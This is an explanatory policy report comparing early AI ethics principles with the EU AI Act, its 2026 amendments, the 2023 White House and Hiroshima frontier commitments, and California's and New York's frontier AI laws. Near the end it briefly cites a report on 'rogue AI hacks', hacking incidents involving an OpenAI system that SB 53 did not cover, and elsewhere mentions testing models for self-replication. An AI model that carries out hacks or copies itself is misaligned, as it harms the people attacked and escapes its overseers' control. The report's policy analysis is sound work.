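The final Act addresses part of this. It strengthens the protection against discrimination: the proposal would have required providers only to examine data for possible biases, but Article 10 also requires them to prevent and mitigate those biases. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation from the deployer when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that significantly affect people. The legislators left privacy to the EU's data protection law, which is reasonable because that law already binds companies and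 a second set of privacy rules would have caused confusion. They also protected autonomy with a wider ban on manipulation, but added almost nothing on the two kinds of well-being.

ALLAI's more ambitious remedies did not make it into the Act. It wanted a duty to act in the interest of the people a system affects, outside assessment of every high-risk system, and certain decisions reserved for humans. It also wanted stakeholders to take part in risk management, and measures to protect the people who oversee AI and ensure their independence. Such protection matters for the recruiter above, who may have the formal authority to overrule the software but work for an employer who dislikes delays.

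The law moved further away from ALLAI's position on sensitive data. The proposal allowed providers to process data such as ethnicity or health to detect bias, and ALLAI wanted to delete this permission. The legislators kept it, and in 2026 they moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. This article is unrelated to the Article 4a in Parliament's 2023 text. There is a good argument for the permission, because a company can hardly test whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The article also allows such processing only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and it requires the company to delete the sensitive data afterwards.

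Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group, made a more fundamental criticism with Karen Yeung and other colleagues in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021). They argued that the Commission was treating fundamental rights like product safety. An engineer can test whether a lift cable will hold, but whether an interference with someone's rights is justified depends on who uses a system, on whom and for what purpose, so a provider cannot settle it in advance by meeting a list of technical requirements. They also objected that the proposal relied heavily on companies assessing themselves and gave affected people no way to complain.

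The legislators responded with several additions. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use AI for credit scoring, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The expert group had recommended such assessments in 2019, but the Commission had left them out of its proposal. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority.

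The AI Act still relies largely on self-assessment. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirm that among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, outside assessment bodies are currently relevant only to biometric systems. A company that makes recruitment software, for example, still checks its own compliance before selling the software. Articles 27 and 85 help after that point, but they do not change the product-safety method that Smuha and colleagues objected to.

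### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the expert group, attacked the guidelines on the day they appeared. In a newspaper article titled "Ethics washing made in Europe", he wrote that he and a colleague had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. His examples were lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, industry representatives insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the final text included only "critical concerns". He still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

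Two months later, the group went further in its June 2019 policy recommendations, calling for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and strict rules on surveillance. The White Paper contained no list of bans, however, and the Commission proposed one only in April 2021, after campaigners and members of the European Parliament had publicly demanded red lines. The group's recommendation may have helped, but the record does not show that it was decisive.

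Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, includes only one of Metzinger's three examples, social scoring. The 2021 proposal banned social scoring only by public authorities and those acting for them, but the current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also covers companies. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. Autonomous weapons are outside the Act because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act also does not ban AI that people cannot understand or control, and Article 14 addresses that worry only for high-risk systems.

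Article 5 also prohibits several practices that were not among those examples, including untargeted collection of facial images from the internet and, except for medical or safety reasons, inferring people's emotions at work or school. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for purposes such as finding abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Metzinger had wanted non-negotiable prohibitions, and some of these have exceptions. But violations carry the Act's highest fines, so the charge of ethics washing is difficult to sustain against the process as a whole, even if it holds against the 2019 text.

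Enforcement has been slow. The prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) found that no authority had announced any action under them a year after they took effect.

### The duties in December 2026

The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. The regulation was signed on 8 July, according to the official record, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

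| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices in the original Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
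| High-risk AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards were late and that many member states had not set up the necessary authorities. Standards matter because the articles are general. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. Without one, it must work out for itself what "effectively overseen" or "sufficiently representative" means. The Commission had originally asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but most of the standards are still incomplete.

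The Omnibus left the text of Articles 9 and 14 unchanged, so the postponement did not weaken the duties on risk management and human oversight that came from the expert group's requirements. Other changes did reduce the Act's reach. Legislators moved machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and instructed the Commission to write equivalent rules into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. They also softened the duty on AI literacy. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI, and now have to take measures that support that knowledge.

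The later dates also extend an exemption for older products to more systems. A company that lawfully puts recruitment software on the market in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers indefinitely without meeting Articles 9 to 15, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

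## The 2023 frontier developer commitments compared with the early principles

While the EU was negotiating the AI Act, the US government asked companies for promises. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight promises, the first of the frontier commitments. Parts of them closely resemble the early principles, but the case that the principles directly influenced them is much weaker than it is for the AI Act.

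### The White House and Hiroshima texts

According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. have staff and outsiders probe models for dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming
2. work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
3. protect unreleased model weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model behaves, from thieves and disloyal employees
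4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example by watermarking them
6. publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Where an undertaking mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that then included GPT-4 and Claude 2. This limit applies to the five undertakings on red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewarding people who report flaws, marking AI-generated content and publishing reports. On the day of the announcement, these five covered no publicly available model, and a company that always stayed slightly behind the leaders might never have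 had to act on them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House changed the test in September 2023, when eight more companies signed. The new test covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

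On 30 October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code recommends eleven actions to any organisation, including universities, that develops the most advanced AI. It has no list of signatories.

The White House document cites none of the early principles. It mentions only NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which borrows a definition from the OECD, and that is a very weak link to the earlier work. Google had published its own principles on safety, bias and social benefit five years before it signed the commitments, so its staff could have drawn on them, but nothing in the document shows that they did.

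The G7, by contrast, states that its code is meant to "build on the existing OECD AI Principles". Like the OECD in 2019, it asks developers to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable. But it took many of its practical measures from the White House commitments. Both texts, for instance, call for protection against insiders "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets".

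### Clause by clause

| Subject | Early principles, 2017–2019 | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary until regulation arrives | Voluntary | Kept |
| Addressees | Governments, researchers, "AI actors"; Google for its own code | Seven named companies | Any developer of advanced AI | Narrower |
| Object | AI systems and their uses | Mostly models beyond the frontier | The most advanced AI systems, including foundation models | Narrower |
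| Safety | Systems should be robust, secure and safe | Internal and external red-teaming | Internal and independent external testing | Kept and more concrete |
| Transparency | Tell people about AI; explain its results | Report on models; mark AI content | Similar, plus telling users, where possible, that they are dealing with AI | Kept in part |
| Bias | Avoid unfair bias | Research it, test for it and report on it | Similar, plus measures on data quality | Kept but weaker |
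| Benefit to society | AI should benefit people | Support work on climate, cancer and cyber threats | Give priority to climate, health and education | Kept |
| Biological and cyber hazards | Not named; Asilomar covers catastrophic risks in general | Named | Named | New |
| Model weights | Security in general | Restricted access and insider-threat detection | Similar | New |
| Explainability | Explanations for people affected | Research on interpretability | Research, and reports that help users interpret outputs | Mostly gone |
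| Redress | Ways to challenge results | None | Only "due process" in general | Gone |
| Human oversight of decisions | Central to the expert group's guidelines | None | Only "human-centricity" in general | Gone |
| Racing | Asilomar: cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety | Share information and standards | Similar | Kept in part |
| Self-improving or self-copying AI | Asilomar: strict controls | Test for self-replication | Also test for the ability to train other models | Controls became tests |

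Some of the 2023 commitments are only loosely continuous with the early principles. In 2018 Google pledged to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. In 2023 it promised to prioritize research on avoiding bias, test for bias and report on it. It could keep those promises and still sell a biased model. The intended audience for transparency also changed. The expert group had in mind people who talk to a machine or receive its decision, whereas the 2023 reports are for anyone deciding whether and how to use a model. Of the 2023 commitments, marking AI-generated images comes closest to the older idea that people should know when they are dealing with AI.

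The Asilomar principles also had publicly named signatories, but the 2023 commitments were new in that competitors made the same specific promises to a government at the same time. These promises were easier to check than the early principles, because an outsider can find out whether a company pays people for reporting flaws but would struggle to establish whether it respects "human-centred values".

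The new hazards reflect a change in the technology. A general-purpose model might explain how to make a pathogen, which a credit-scoring program cannot do. The expert group had worried about people attacking AI systems, whereas the companies promised to test whether AI systems could help people attack others.

### What fell away

Under the OECD's 2019 principles, a person harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it, using understandable information about the factors behind it. The closest commitment in the White House text is a promise of research on the interpretability of AI decisions. Such research may eventually help a rejected loan applicant, but it doesn't give the applicant an explanation or anyone to complain to.

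Much of this has a reasonable explanation. The company that trains a language model often does not know which banks use it, so the bank is better placed to explain a refusal or have an employee review it. The AI Act divides responsibility roughly this way for high-risk systems. But several of the seven companies also sold chatbots directly to the public, and they could have promised those users some form of redress.

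Under the Asilomar principle on racing, developers should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety. The White House commitments kept the cooperation, in the form of shared information and standards, but no company promised to slow down if a competitor became reckless. The Asilomar principles also included strict controls on self-improving and self-copying systems. The companies promised only to give "significant attention" to self-replication when testing, and did not specify what they would do if a model turned out to be capable of it.

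"Self-replicate" appears in both documents, but it is a common term in AI safety, so this is mere resemblance.

### How far the companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues broke the eight undertakings into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three: secure storage, a programme to detect insider threats, and access only for staff who need it. They then looked for evidence in documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, covering all 16 signatories, including Apple, which had joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on about 76 per cent, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

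The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The original seven companies averaged 69 per cent, although Inflection reached only 37.

Scores varied widely between the undertakings. Companies did best on marking AI content, averaging 92 per cent, partly because those without audio or image models passed automatically. The eight with such models averaged 84 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every hazard on the White House list, and only they showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

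Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Their average was poor on either of the paper's two figures, 17 per cent in the abstract and 22.9 per cent in the results. The difference corresponds to one company, Palantir, which scores 0 in one part of the paper and 100 per cent in another.

These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Only the sixth undertaking clearly obliges companies to publish reports, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights, so a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did not report what it did. Other scores were generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The study also cannot show what the companies would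 have done without the commitments. For example, all 16 described their models' capabilities, but they also had a commercial reason to do so.

At the November 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

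A company can also withdraw a promise altogether, as Google did on 4 February 2025 when it removed its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika explained the change by pointing to global competition for leadership in AI. They wrote that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that "supports national security", as quoted in Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In its new principles, Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). The privacy organisation EPIC objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the vaguer wording would allow military and surveillance uses.

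The pledge had some effect while it lasted, since Google did not renew its contract for the military project that had prompted it. But Google could end the pledge just by revising a web page, and it faced no penalty for doing so.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Few defenders of the commitments claimed they were enough. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (DWT, 2023) argued that legislation takes time, and that the commitments provided some accountability in the meantime and a possible framework for later rules. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same ones in countries with different legal systems. This flexibility is an advantage because nobody yet knows which tests work best.

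Critics complained mainly about enforcement. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account (*Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules*, Fortune, 2023). Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company look active when it has changed nothing. They recommend precise wording, promises suited to each company's role, and regular public evidence of what companies have done.

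The G7 did act on part of this. It had promised to develop monitoring tools, and the OECD later introduced a reporting system for the Hiroshima code. *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed the first reports, from 20 organisations. The system makes answers easier to compare, but reporting is still voluntary and the organisations still report on themselves.

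The best argument for the commitments is that legislators later made some of the same practices compulsory. Critics can reply that companies were able to ignore the commitments for several years before that.

### From commitments to duties

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 organisations, including companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made new commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, restates the eight White House undertakings almost word for word. Each signatory also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

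This gave the tests a consequence, which the White House text lacked, although each company still set its own thresholds.

| Instrument | Voluntary undertaking | What became binding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework | A duty to publish one, through later laws in California and New York | The commitments remain voluntary |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Red-team powerful models | A duty to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing | Duty applies since August 2025; the code is optional |
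| California's SB 53 | Explain changes in the approach to safety | A duty to publish and justify material changes to the framework within 30 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Share information about dangers with governments | A duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July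 2025, describes one way to comply and includes a safety framework similar to the one promised in Seoul. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Commission could start fining providers in August 2026.

In June 2023, a month before the White House announcement, the European Parliament proposed that independent experts help to evaluate foundation models, so Article 55 cannot be credited simply to the White House. Recital 110 is better evidence of influence. It refers to "international approaches" and repeats the Hiroshima code's list of hazards almost word for word, including a chain reaction that could affect an entire city. The G7 had taken several items on that list from the White House, so some American wording did reach EU law, though only in a recital.

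In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature stated that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It considered mandatory reporting necessary because some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The findings are direct evidence that voluntary practice shaped the law, although they mention neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments.

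SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. It defines these as developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must describe how they set thresholds, use outside assessors and secure unreleased weights. A company could still delete a pledge, as Google did, but if this materially changed the framework, it would have to publish the new version and explain why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

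The strongest promise from Seoul did not become a general duty under SB 53, which does not prohibit a developer from releasing a model whose risks exceed its thresholds. If a company's own framework rules this out, the company must comply. Stricter frameworks therefore create stricter legal duties, which gives companies a reason to commit to less in them. The penalties are also modest for firms of this size. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million.

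The reporting duty also has gaps. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" in SB 53 involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's finding about voluntary frameworks nearly verbatim. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including when a large developer breaks its own framework. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

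Wang and colleagues found that the White House commitments lacked independent checking, and it is still largely absent in California. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no state law requires frontier developers to be audited or sets a safety standard that models must meet before release. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

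The federal government, which started the process, is now trying to restrain the states. An executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).
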